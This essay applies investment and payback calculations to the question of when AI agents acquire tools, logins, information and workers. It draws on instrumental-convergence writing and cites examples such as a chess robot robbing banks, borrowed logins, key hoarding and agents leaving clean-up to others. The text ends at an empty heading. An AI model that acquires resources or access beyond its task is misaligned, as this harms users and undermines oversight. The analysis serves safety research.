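# Capital investment and payback reasoning as a model of how AI agents acquire resources

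## Why an agent's acquisitions can be treated as investments

Capital investment means giving something up now for a larger gain later. A firm that buys a machine spends cash upfront and earns it back over the years the machine runs. AI agents, which are programs that take a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, face similar choices whenever they can spend time or money on a tool, a login or a piece of information before starting work. The standard methods economists use to decide whether a machine is worth its price can also help determine when it is worthwhile for an agent to gather resources. That matters to researchers who worry that capable AI systems will gather far more than their tasks require.

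Suppose an agent has 100 steps to process as many files as it can. If it starts at once and handles one file per step, it finishes 100. If it first spends 20 steps writing a program that doubles its speed, it handles two files per step for the remaining 80 and finishes 160. In a 30-step run, writing the same program would reduce its total from 30 files to 20, because only 10 steps would be left to use it.

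Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, has terms for the parts of this example. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treats the field as a framework for making decisions in sequence when their consequences arrive late. The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. For agents built on language models, the policy takes in the history of observations, actions and rewards and gives a probability for each possible next action, which is mostly text (*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, 2026). An episode is one run of the task from start to end, after which the environment normally resets, so the files go back to how they were and the tool disappears. Tasks with no natural end are called continuing tasks (Rose-Hulman course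 slides, 2020). The reward is a number that the environment returns at each step, here one point per file, and the return is the total reward over the episode.

Later rewards often count for less in that total. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it in financial terms, as determining the present value of future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a file finished 20 steps from now counts for about 82% as much as a file finished now, and the tool is still worth writing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same file counts for about 12%, and the tool is not worth writing even with all 100 steps available.

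The horizon is the number of steps over which an action's consequences count, either in the agent's decisions or in the training that shaped it. It can be shorter than the episode. If training credited each action only with what happened in the next 15 steps, the decision to start writing the tool would get no credit, because the tool processes its first file only after 20 steps.

Rewards in language-model agents' tasks are typically sparse, according to *TAPO* (2026), a paper on training such agents. The environment signals success or failure only at the end. Suppose the file agent passes if it finishes 90 files. It can do that by starting at once, so the 60 extra files that the tool makes possible earn no reward. If the pass mark were 150, the agent could pass only by using the tool.

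### The claim that most goals call for resources

The tool helps the file agent regardless of what the files contain. Instrumental acquisition means getting access, tools, information, resources or position because they help with something else. According to a well-known argument, agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these was acquiring resources. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that more space, time, matter and free energy help a system do better at almost any goal, and he thought this applied to neural networks and theorem provers alike. His running example was a robot that cares only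 about winning chess games. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. So in a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he concluded that even this goal gives the robot reasons to break into computers and rob banks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, he pointed out, but nobody would say they have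 a drive to do it. They have that reason only as long as filing is worth doing for the sake of something else, and the same is true of an agent's reasons for pursuing the things on Bostrom's list.

The "therefore" in Bostrom's sentence also needs defending. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) breaks the thesis into separate claims. Under Goal Realization, certain acquisitions would help with a wide range of goals. Under Goal Pursuit, a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those acquisitions. Under Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, those agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

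Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals and that he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So the fact that money would help him doesn't mean he will do anything to get it. He adds that very few people want to control the world, and that most would find the prospect unappealing even if they could manage it.

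The distinction is sound, and anyone who argues that an agent will do something because it would help needs to justify that inference. Thorstad's evidence that AI systems would show similar restraint is weaker. Part of it is a conversation in which he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he concedes was far from the best, whether it would give every living person a tumour to cure cancer faster. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but an answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long task when a useful login is available.

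### From useful to worth the price

Thorstad attributes the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit to an agent's other values. A second gap exists even for an agent with a single goal and no scruples, because acquiring something uses up steps or other resources. The file agent's tool helps it process files, but with 30 steps left, an agent that cares only about processed files does better without it. On the investment view, an acquisition must be useful enough, and soon enough, to make up for the resources used to acquire it.

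The classic texts already contain part of this argument. Omohundro described efficiency improvements as investments, with a one-time cost and benefits over the lifetime of the system, and inferred that systems will work rapidly to make them. This follows almost automatically for a system that expects to run forever and does not discount future benefits, since any steady gain eventually repays any fixed cost. The inference is not automatic for an agent with 100 steps, because the cost may be a fifth of everything the agent has, as in the file example. Whether the gain covers that cost depends on numbers that a general argument about drives leaves out.

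Bostrom was more careful, though some of his qualifications are in footnotes. He noted that an agent might decline to develop a technology because it foresees no use for it or because the expected benefit doesn't justify the development cost. A high discount rate, which gives future benefits little weight, can have the same effect. Agents without a cheap way to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may find it "not cost-effective" to invest in getting more. A latecomer may find that competitors have already taken all the resources within reach.

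Even Bostrom's most striking case for unlimited acquisition assumes that gathering more resources has no relevant cost to the agent. Under that assumption, he argued, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources indefinitely to check and recheck that it has 32. Each new check is worth less than the last, so even a small cost per check would eventually make the agent stop.

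The time an agent has to reach its goal also limits which acquisitions are worthwhile. Computer scientist Stuart Russell has a much-repeated line that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead, meaning that even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to survive. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) accept this but add that survival helps the robot only until it has fetched the coffee. They are concerned with policies whose goals cover long periods and large scales, because such goals give large acquisitions time to return more than they took to obtain.

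Treating acquisitions as investments splits the broad claim that agents will seek resources into narrower claims about what an acquisition requires, what it yields and how long that takes. The worry about resource-seeking remains, because an agent that can acquire resources easily and has a long planning horizon may still behave exactly as Omohundro feared.

### The parts of an investment

Applying the calculation to an agent requires a counterpart for each part of an ordinary investment. A firm considers the outlay, the yield, and the asset's lifetime, upkeep, and resale value. An agent's outlay is the steps, money, or reward it gives up, or the penalty it risks, before the acquisition helps. The table gives typical entries for four kinds of acquisition.

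| | Tool (a script) | Access (a login) | Information (a file index) | Position (a spot near the work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outlay** | Steps spent writing and testing it | Steps or fees spent getting it, risk of a penalty | Steps spent reading or searching | Steps spent moving, work passed up on the way |
| **Yield** | More files per step | Files that were out of reach before | Fewer wrong choices | Shorter trips, more options |
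| **Lifetime** | Until a reset or a change of file format | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Until the facts change | Until the work moves or a rival takes the spot |
| **Upkeep** | Repairs | Renewals | Storage and rechecking | Work passed up elsewhere in order to stay |
| **Resale** | Parts for another script | Usually none | Possible, and the seller keeps a copy | Possible if someone else wants the spot |

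Treating all four as assets of one kind has a precedent. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of an agent gathering resources, which include technology and the means of reaching new regions as well as energy and matter. They also define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action that uses some resources along the way but doesn't permanently reduce them. Their example is solar panels, which take a good deal of energy to make but later replace it by collecting more.

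The entry in the outlay row is easy to underestimate. Bostrom observed that the resources needed to adopt a technology include those spent learning to use it and fitting it to whatever is already in place. For the file agent, that means the steps spent discovering that the new script fails on one kind of file.

In the standard formal treatment, as Bostrom notes, information yields a return only if it can affect the agent's decisions. An agent with reliable expert advice on hand may have little use for knowledge of its own. Knowledge also requires upkeep, because it takes up storage and processing. Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of getting rid of an asset that is no longer worth its upkeep. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

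The biggest difference between agents and firms is that an agent can't resell a bad investment. If it spends 20 steps on a script it turns out not to need, it can't get those steps back, whereas a company can sell an unwanted lorry and recover part of the price. Steps may also be the agent's scarcest resource in an episode of fixed length.

An agent has a reason to acquire resources early because, as Omohundro pointed out, it can then use them for longer. A login acquired at step 5 of a task is worth more than the same login acquired at step 95. An agent that gets to a resource first can also keep others from using it.

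### Who does the calculation

A calculation of this kind can enter the picture in three ways, and arguments about AI agents often slide from one to another.

An agent may plan by comparing the rewards it predicts from different actions. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, a system that chooses actions using learned models of its environment. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions over a fixed number of future steps. One model predicts where each sequence would lead, another estimates the total reward along the way, and the system refines its choice toward the sequences with high estimated rewards. A firm compares projects in much the same way, and both methods ignore gains beyond the planning window. When Ngo and colleagues wrote, it was an open question how far ordinary neural-network policies plan internally in a similar way, without a separate planning component, though they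 expected such planning to become much more extensive. Language-model agents can also write their plans out as text.

Training may also produce investment-like behaviour without anyone calculating whether an acquisition is worthwhile. It strengthens behaviour that preceded high reward. If writing a tool early happened to raise the return in enough episodes, the policy comes to write tools early, whether or not anything inside it represents the effort involved and the later benefit. Ngo and colleagues suggest that because many real tasks require acquiring resources, training could consistently reinforce acquisition as a goal in its own right.

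A small experiment by Langosco and co-workers, which both Ngo and colleagues and Thorstad discuss, shows how such a habit can persist after it stops being useful. The agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth picking up. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent went on collecting keys it had no use for. A planner that knew the real reward would have stopped. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He is probably right that these models can explain the mistake, but experiments on how they act as agents are needed to show whether they also avoid it.

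The remaining user is an observer, such as a developer or safety researcher, who wants to predict what an agent will do. Bostrom proposed instrumental convergence partly to help with this. An observer who doesn't know an agent's final goal may still be able to infer some of its nearer aims, and the inference improves as the agent gets better at recognising what would serve its goal. The prediction is coarse. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare it to playing against a far stronger chess program, when you can't foresee its next move but know it will win. They also warn that their model assumes an agent that finds the best plan available, and that it can't be used to determine when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way.

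To forecast an agent's acquisitions, an observer therefore needs some reason to think that the agent behaves as if it had calculated the costs and returns. Omohundro suggested competition as one reason, because rivals exploit an agent that wastes resources, and this pressure pushes it toward rational economic behaviour. He conceded that economic and evolutionary pressure corrects only the mistakes that competitors are currently exploiting. Training has a similar limit, since it corrects only the mistakes that reduce reward in the episodes it runs.

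Suppose a developer trains the file agent in 30-step episodes, which are too short for the tool to be worth writing, and then gives it 100 steps. An agent that plans for 100 steps will write the tool, but one that only follows its habits from training may start on the files at once, because training rewarded that. An observer who correctly calculates that the tool is worth writing over 100 steps will still mispredict this second case unless they also know how long the training episodes were.

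## The break-even calculation for a single acquisition

Whether the file agent should write its tool depends on what resources the tool takes to write, how much it adds at each step and how many steps remain. Finance has two standard ways to combine these figures. The net present value (NPV) of an investment is the discounted value of what it brings in minus the discounted value of what it costs. OpenStax's *Summary* of its textbook chapter on the subject advises accepting a project if its NPV is positive and rejecting it if negative. The payback period is the time until the accumulated gains equal the upfront cost. The simple version counts a gain at step 50 the same as one at step 1, whereas the discounted payback period first reduces each gain according to its delay.

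### One payment, then a gain at every step

Suppose an agent gives up c points of reward now and then gains an extra g points at each of the next H steps. The first gain comes one step after the payment and has weight γ, the second has weight γ², and the last has weight γ^H. The gains are therefore worth g times S, where

S = γ + γ² + … + γ^H.

Multiplying S by γ moves every term one place along, so γS = γ² + γ³ + … + γ^(H+1). Subtracting this from S cancels everything except the first term of one series and the last term of the other, which leaves (1 − γ)S = γ − γ^(H+1). Dividing by 1 − γ and taking off the cost gives

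NPV = −c + gγ(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ).

Without discounting, the NPV is gH − c. The table shows the result for a purchase that costs 20 points and yields 1 point per step.

| Steps of use (H) | NPV, no discounting | NPV, γ = 0.99 | NPV, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −10.5 | −12.4 |
| 20 | 0 | −2.0 | −7.8 |
| 23 | 3 | 0.4 | −6.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 12.8 | −3.4 |
| 80 | 60 | 34.7 | −1.3 |
| No end | No limit | 79 | −1 |

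Without discounting, the purchase breaks even after 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 it takes 23 steps, because the first 22 gains add up to only 19.6 points after discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95 the purchase never breaks even, however long the episode lasts, because even an endless series of gains adds up to 0.95/0.05 = 19 points, one less than the price.

Setting the NPV to zero and solving for the number of steps gives the discounted payback period for any such purchase:

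n = ln(1 − c(1 − γ)/(gγ)) / ln γ, rounded up to a whole step.

The logarithm in the numerator exists only if c(1 − γ) is smaller than gγ. If it isn't, the purchase never pays.

A firm would reach the same answer using an interest rate r, which is related to the discount factor by γ = 1/(1 + r), so r = (1 − γ)/γ. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) lists this among the standard interpretations of discounting. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of about 1.01% per step, and 0.95 to about 5.26%. The purchase in the table returns 5% of its price, or 1 point, at each step. At 5.26%, 20 points in a bank would earn about 1.05 points per step, so the purchase would never catch up. An agent that maximises discounted reward has no bank, but r still works as its hurdle rate, the minimum rate of return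 an investor demands before investing.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive the same condition from a different problem, in which an agent gives up some reward once to try an unfamiliar option and may collect a dividend at every later step. If the episode never ends, the trial is worthwhile when ln(1 + D/Δ) > −ln γ, or equivalently D/Δ > r, where Δ is the reward given up and D is the expected dividend per step. They also point out that the discount factor in reinforcement learning is mostly treated as a computational convenience. A developer who picks 0.95 over 0.99 for that reason has ruled out every acquisition that returns, per step, less than 5.26% of what the agent gives up for it, perhaps without meaning to.

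A constant chance of interruption acts the same way, since γ can stand for the probability that the episode continues for another step, as in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). If an agent discounts at 0.99 and also faces a 4% chance of interruption at each step, the two factors multiply to 0.9504, and the 20-point purchase no longer pays. The equivalence fails if the agent's own actions change the chance of interruption, for example when using a borrowed login makes someone more likely to shut the agent down.

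### The last step at which buying pays

In an episode of T steps, an agent that buys at step t has T − t steps in which to collect gains. It breaks even if T − t is at least the discounted payback period n, so the last worthwhile step to buy is T − n. In a 100-step episode with a discount factor of 0.99, that is step 77. Buying then gains about 0.4 points overall, while buying at step 78 loses about 0.4. Without discounting, a purchase at step 80 exactly recovers its cost, and step 79 is the last that leaves a profit. Discounting to the start of the episode instead of to the purchase doesn't change the break-even step, because it multiplies the cost and the gains by the same factor.

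Delaying a purchase is rarely a good idea, even if the purchase would still be worthwhile later. Waiting one step postpones the cost, which saves (1 − γ)c, but gives up one gain worth γg. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent saves 0.2 points by waiting and loses 0.99. Waiting is better only if r exceeds g/c, and in that case the purchase is never worthwhile. So an agent that knows its gains and knows they will stay constant should buy at once or never. If the gains are uncertain, waiting can be worthwhile.

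*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026), a benchmark for tool-making agents, shows how the deadline works when gains come irregularly. It describes building a reusable tool as a fixed investment made now for possible reuse later. Agents face a stream of 60 math problems of eight types. At each turn, each of the three common types has about a 28% chance of coming up, and each of the five rare types has a 3% chance. In one version of the task, building a tool deducts a stated number of points, and the tool then earns one point for every problem of its type, including the one on which the agent builds it.

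If building a tool for a common type takes 10 points, the tool must earn 9 more points after the current problem to break even. That takes about 32 more problems on average, so an agent that knew the rates should build it no later than problem 28. A tool for a rare type would earn fewer than 3 points on average even if the agent built it on the first problem. If building takes 24 points, almost no tool is worth building. The best choices in hindsight, with a limit of three tools, then average 0.04 tools per stream, compared with 3 when building takes no points.

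### Estimating the cost and the gain

The formula uses only a few numbers, but each is easy to get wrong. *TRACER* (2026) provides one published estimate, for a method that trains language-model agents to keep less old tool output in the text they reread at each step. The training cost $2,800. Each later session used about 39,000 fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, which saved about 11.7 cents at $3 per million tokens. At 1,000 sessions a day, the training pays for itself in about 24 days, or 42 days if tokens cost $1.70 per million. Here the developer, rather than the agent, pays for the training and receives the savings, but the calculation is still the simple payback period, the initial cost divided by the savings per day.

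The estimate leaves out maintenance, retries and the cost of the model that writes the summaries. A regular upkeep cost reduces the gain at each step by the same amount. If the omitted items used up a third of the saving, payback would take about 36 days instead of 24.

The break-even calculation should also include the cost of failed attempts. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an expensive language model writes a control program for a robot task once, and a cheap system then runs the program as often as needed. The median successful attempt cost $6.69, but many attempts failed, some at a cost of over $100. Including failures, total spending came to $55 per working program, about eight times the median. An agent that budgets for the median success will therefore underestimate its payback time by a factor of about eight.

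The gain can also be close to zero or negative. In *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote themselves a reusable set of instructions, called a skill, and then did a task with it in a fresh workspace. Counting the writing, this took about 2.6 times as many tokens as doing the task directly for the model Qwen3.6-Plus, and nearly 5 times as many for MiniMax-M2.7. Those figures cover a single use of each skill, so a loss is to be expected, and a skill that helps could still make up for the extra tokens over many uses. Some skills did harm, however, and reusing a skill like that would never make up for the tokens used to write it. Under one of the two agent programs tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 78% without skills and 5% with skills it had written beforehand.

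The number of steps for which the acquisition helps, H, may be smaller than the number left in the episode, for example if a change in the data makes an acquired tool unreliable. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProofBench*, had two DeepSeek models write programs that check whether an agent has completed a web task correctly. They then changed the tasks' starting data but not the instructions. Among the programs that had judged every original case correctly, 83 of the smaller model's 89 and 80 of the larger model's 83 still judged every case correctly after the change. One program had stored the status "Active" from the data it was written on, so it rejected correct work once the true starting status was "Dormant".

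### When the agent pays in time

The file agent pays for its tool in steps, during which it processes nothing. Suppose setup takes k steps and afterwards raises output by a fraction u, so that an agent handling one file per step now handles 1 + u. In an episode of T steps it finishes (T − k)(1 + u) files with the setup and T without. The setup pays off if (T − k)(1 + u) > T, which rearranges to

T > k(1 + u)/u.

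An agent that spends 10 steps on setup to work 25% faster finishes more files only if the episode exceeds 50 steps. In a 50-step episode, it works for 40 steps at 1.25 files per step and finishes 50 files, the same number as without the setup. The file agent's tool takes 20 steps and doubles output, so its threshold is 40 steps. The tool therefore helps in a 100-step run and hurts in a 30-step one.

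The threshold also equals k + k/u, meaning k steps of setup followed by k/u steps of use to catch up. The setup steps are easy to overlook. An agent with 45 steps left might reason that 40 steps of use are enough to recover a 10-step setup, but it would have only 35 steps of use and would finish fewer than 44 files. Smaller improvements need longer episodes, so if the same setup raised output by only 5%, the episode would have to exceed 210 steps.

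Archaeologists use this calculation to work out when it made sense for people in the past to improve their tools. Buonasera (2015), in *Modeling the costs and benefits of manufacturing expedient milling tools*, had volunteers grind grass seed on flat stones and on stones with a shallow hollow. The flat stone produced about 27 grams of flour an hour, and a hollowed one of similar size produced about 64. Making the hollow in sandstone takes about 2.2 hours, and the faster grinding makes up that time after 1.6 hours of use. Granite is much harder to shape, so the hollow takes 6.5 hours to make, and making up that time takes 4.7 hours of grinding. These figures leave out the time spent finding the stone and making the hammers, so the true thresholds are higher. Buonasera also assumed that a granite hollow grinds as fast as a sandstone one.

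Buonasera also expressed the sandstone threshold as an amount of work, about 102 grams of flour. The file agent's threshold can be converted the same way. If the agent has a fixed number of files and wants to finish as soon as possible, the 10-step setup saves time only if there are more than 50 files. Buonasera found that enlarging a granite hollow by 1,000 square centimetres would save time overall only for someone who expected to grind over 2 kilograms of flour, which might be more than people on the move needed during a short stay.

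Discounting makes setup harder to justify because the lost output comes before the gains. In an endless episode, setup is worthwhile only if γ^k is greater than 1/(1 + u). For the 10-step setup with a 25% improvement, that requires a discount factor above about 0.978. At 0.99, the setup is worthwhile if the episode lasts at least 65 steps. For the file agent's doubling tool, the discount factor must be above about 0.966.

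### When only passing counts

When an agent's only reward is for passing, extra output matters only if it changes whether the agent passes. Let p(T) be the chance of passing in T steps without the acquisition and q(T) the chance with it. An acquisition that takes k steps is worthwhile if q(T − k) > p(T). Subtracting p(T − k) from both sides splits this into two effects:

q(T − k) − p(T − k) > p(T) − p(T − k).

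The left side is how much the acquisition raises the chance of success in the remaining time, and the right side is how much the lost time lowers that chance.

Suppose the file agent is looking for one fact, and each file it opens has an independent 2% chance of containing it. With 100 steps and no tool, it opens 100 files and succeeds 86.7% of the time. Getting the tool takes 20 steps. Opening one file in each of the remaining 80 steps would reduce the chance of success to 80.1%, but the tool lets the agent open 160 files in that time, which raises the chance to 96.1%. With only 30 steps, the agent does better without the tool. Losing 20 steps cuts its chance of success from 45.5% to 18.3%, and the tool raises it to only 33.2%.

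The two options still break even at 40 steps because every extra file helps, but the size of the benefit is very different. In a 400-step run, the tool lets the agent open 760 files instead of 400, but the agent would succeed 99.97% of the time without it, so even a tiny fee would make the tool a bad purchase. A longer episode always makes a lasting tool more valuable when reward depends on output, but with a pass mark the tool's value rises and then falls as the agent becomes nearly certain to succeed without it.

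The discount factor doesn't affect the decision if the reward arrives at the same final step whether or not the agent makes the acquisition, because discounting then reduces both expected rewards by the same proportion and can't change which is larger. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95, which would reject the 20-point purchase in every episode, could then still have reason to spend 20 steps on a tool. If the episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, the discount factor does matter, because earlier success is worth more.

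### Where payback and NPV rank options differently

For a single purchase with constant gains, the NPV and discounted payback methods agree. The NPV is positive whenever the gains last longer than the exact discounted payback time. The methods can disagree when an agent has to choose between purchases.

Suppose an agent can buy a small script for 5 points that yields 0.5 points per step, or a large one for 20 points that yields 1 point per step, and needs only one. The small script pays back in 10 steps and the large one in 20, so an agent that chooses the shorter payback period always buys the small one. With 80 steps left and no discounting, the small script has an NPV of 35 and the large one an NPV of 60. With 25 steps left, the small script has the higher NPV, 7.5 against 5. The two are equal at 30 steps, when the large script's extra half point per step has covered its extra cost of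 15 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the large script has the higher NPV only if at least 36 steps remain.

The payback period doesn't reflect this because it excludes everything after the cost is recovered. A teaching text from UBC Sauder (2020), a Canadian business school, gives the example of two coconut trees whose harvests are each worth $25 a year for four years and then differ. If the trees cost the same and repay that cost within the four years, they have the same payback period, even if one later earns far more.

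Firms still use payback widely, with some justification. Sokolov (2023), in *NPV, IRR, PI, PP, and DPP*, argues that the best measure depends on what the investor is unsure about. NPV is right when everything is certain, but plain and discounted payback are better when the investor doesn't know how long the project will last and can't put probabilities on it. An agent whose user might stop it at any moment is in that position. The small script leaves the agent better off than the large one if it is stopped at any point before step 30, and breaks even by step 10. If the agent knows the chance of being stopped, and that chance is constant, it can include the chance in γ and use NPV.

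### Costs that come after the gains

An agent's acquisition can also have large costs after the initial purchase, such as repairing a script when a file format changes or removing temporary accounts before handing over the work. Suppose the 20-point purchase yields 1 point per step but needs a 25-point repair at step 40. Its running total reaches zero at step 20, climbs to 20 by step 40, drops to −5 with the repair and returns to zero at step 45, so the payback date could be either step 20 or step 45.

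*Defining the payback period for nonconventional cash flows* (Sokolov, 2025) compares three definitions that academics and practitioners have proposed for such cases. The first uses the first time the running total reaches zero, here step 20. The second uses the last time, here step 45. The third uses the first time the gains so far cover all the costs the project will ever have, which is also step 45 here. The second and third definitions give different answers if the repair costs only 5 points and comes at step 60. The running total then never falls back below zero, so the first two definitions both give step 20, but the third gives step 25.

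Sokolov proves that only the last break-even point satisfies a small set of reasonable conditions, and the same result holds for discounted payback. One condition is that if two projects each pay back by a given date, the two together should as well. The first break-even point fails this test. Suppose one script costs 10 points, yields 1 point per step and needs a 20-point repair at step 11, while another costs 20 points, yields 1 point per step and needs no repairs. Each reaches zero within 20 steps, but an agent that buys both stays below zero until step 25. If a late cost leaves the total permanently below zero, the last break-even point never comes and the payback period is infinite, even though the purchase looked profitable for a while.

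NPV avoids the ambiguity about dates because it adds up every gain and loss, but discounting can make a late loss look small. Suppose the 20-point purchase yields 1 point per step for 60 steps and then requires a clean-up that takes 45 points. Without discounting, it loses 5 points. With a discount factor of 0.98, the clean-up counts for only 13.4 points and the NPV is about +1. With a factor of 0.96, the clean-up counts for only 3.9 points, but the gains shrink to 21.9 points and the NPV is about −2. So a shorter-sighted agent doesn't always acquire less. It is less willing to give up points upfront, but also less concerned about losing them later. If its episode ends at step 59, it makes an undiscounted profit of 39 points and leaves the clean-up to someone else.

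## Assets that compound, and when to stop acquiring

Some acquisitions help an agent get more of the same, as when it spends its earnings on computing time that lets it earn more. The file agent's script makes the agent faster but can't write more scripts. If the file agent instead ran worker programs, each worker could spend a step either processing files worth 0.1 points or doing a tenth of the work of setting up another worker. While all the workers were building, their number would grow by about 10% per step and double roughly every seven steps. The break-even formula for a single purchase isn't enough to value a new worker, because its value depends on whether the agent later uses it to process files or to build.

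### Comparing growth with the discount rate

Tannira and Bettencourt propose that an agent should keep waiting or investing while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, then stop and collect when the two are equal. The growth rate is the proportion by which one more step of waiting would increase the reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discount rate is about 5% per step.

Suppose an agent has an account that gains one point per step and that it can empty only once. After 10 steps, waiting one more step increases the balance by 10%, which outweighs the 5% lost to discounting. After 20 steps, the next point adds only 5%, so the agent should collect. Waiting until step 40 would double the balance but reduce its discounted value by about a quarter. The rule gives a date only because the account's growth rate falls to the discount rate. If the balance grew by a constant 10%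 per step, waiting would always be better than collecting, and if it grew by a constant 3%, the agent should collect at once.

Tannira and Bettencourt call this a point problem, because the agent acts once. In a path problem, the agent divides a stock between present use and investment at every step, as the file agent does with its workers' output. The same rule covers both, because the agent can compare harvesting one unit of output now with investing it and harvesting the result later. If investing the unit would raise the discounted total, the agent is harvesting too much now.

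The best plan depends on how reward grows with the size of the harvest. If the tenth point harvested in a step is worth as much as the first, spreading the harvest out gains nothing, so the agent should put all its output into building, then all of it into harvesting. If each extra point in a step is worth less than the one before, the agent should do some of both. In Tannira and Bettencourt's simplest example, the reward is the logarithm of the harvest, and the unharvested stock grows by a fixed percentage. With growth of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99, the best plan is to harvest 1% of the stock at every step, and the stock still grows by 8.9%.

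The comparison also identifies stocks that an agent should run down. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) applies it to a renewable resource whose growth slows as it becomes plentiful. The best plan is to sustain the resource only if it grows faster than society discounts the future, and otherwise to deplete it like a mine. So heavy discounting makes an agent less inclined to build up a stock and more inclined to use up the one it has.

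### Build first, harvest at the end

The file agent earns one point for each unit of output it harvests, however many it harvests in a step, so its best plan should be to reinvest all its output up to some point and harvest all of it after that. Woodward (2024), in *Optimal control with constraints and MRAP problems*, derives when to switch for an episode of fixed length without discounting. In his example, an asset produces output in proportion to its size, and the owner can consume or reinvest the output but can't consume the asset itself.

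The result follows from comparing two uses of one unit of output when s steps remain. Harvesting it earns 1 point. Reinvesting it creates another worker, which produces a points per step and so earns a × s points if it processes files until the end. Reinvesting is therefore better when more than 1/a steps remain, and the advantage is larger still if the new worker spends some of its time building. With fewer steps left, the new worker can't earn back the point used to create it. So the agent should reinvest everything until 1/a steps remain, which is the simple payback period of one worker, and then harvest everything.

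With a = 0.1 and 50 steps, the agent builds for 40 steps and harvests for 10. If growth compounds continuously, one worker becomes e⁴, or about 54.6, by step 40. These workers then produce 5.46 points per step for 10 steps, or 54.6 points in total. If new workers join only at the end of each step, growth is slightly slower and the total is 45.3. Harvesting throughout earns only 5. In general, with continuous compounding, the best plan for an episode of T steps earns e^(aT − 1) points per initial worker, while harvesting throughout earns aT. In an episode shorter than 10 steps, the agent should never build.

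| Steps spent building (of 50) | Workers at the switch | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 22.2 |
| 35 | 33.1 | 49.7 |
| 40 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| 45 | 90.0 | 45.0 |
| 48 | 121.5 | 24.3 |
| 50 | 148.4 | 0 |

Switching from investing to harvesting five steps late loses about twice as much as switching five steps early, so an agent that isn't sure when its episode will end has some reason to switch early. Continuing to invest for too long is also a mistake to look for in language-model agents.

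The plan would mislead anyone watching the agent. An agent that cares only about processed files processes none for the first 40 steps, so during that time it looks the same as one that wants workers for their own sake. In a 100-step episode, this phase lasts 90 steps and leaves the agent with about 8,100 workers. Doubling the episode length multiplies the peak number of workers by almost 150.

The harvest phase exists because workers are worth nothing once the episode ends. If the agent also earned a point for every worker it had at the end, it would build until the last step and finish with 148. A developer who scores an agent on its final holdings removes its reason to stop acquiring.

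If the episode never ends, the agent never harvests and earns nothing, because the harvest always starts 10 steps before the end. Woodward asks his students what in this set-up conflicts with economic intuition. One likely answer is the lack of discounting, though adding some doesn't necessarily make the agent harvest. Tannira and Bettencourt find that with linear reward and a constant growth rate above the discount rate, the agent still postpones the harvest forever. It starts to harvest only if something makes additional output less valuable or additional workers less productive.

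### Workers that fail

Workers, like scripts and logins, can stop working. UCCS's *Elements of Optimal Control Theory*, a University of Colorado teaching handout, works out the effect of such losses for a wasp colony. Workers gather food, which the colony turns into either more workers or new queens and males. Only the young queens survive the season, so the colony's success depends on how many reproductive wasps it has at the end. Workers die at a constant rate μ. The best plan is to raise only workers at first and then only queens and males, switching when the number of steps left is

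s = −ln(1 − μ/a)/μ,

where a is the rate at which each worker can add new ones. As the death rate approaches zero, s approaches the 1/a of the earlier case. Discounting at the same rate would move the switch by the same amount, and for an agent that faces both, μ in this formula is the sum of the two rates.

If 5% of the file agent's workers fail in each step, it should switch 14 steps before the end instead of 10, because a new worker takes longer on average to earn back its point. The total changes much more, falling from 54.6 points to 6.1, because the number of workers grows by only 5% per step while the agent is building and reaches about six at the switch. If the failure rate and the discount rate add up to 10% or more, building workers is never worthwhile, however long the episode is.

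### Diminishing returns

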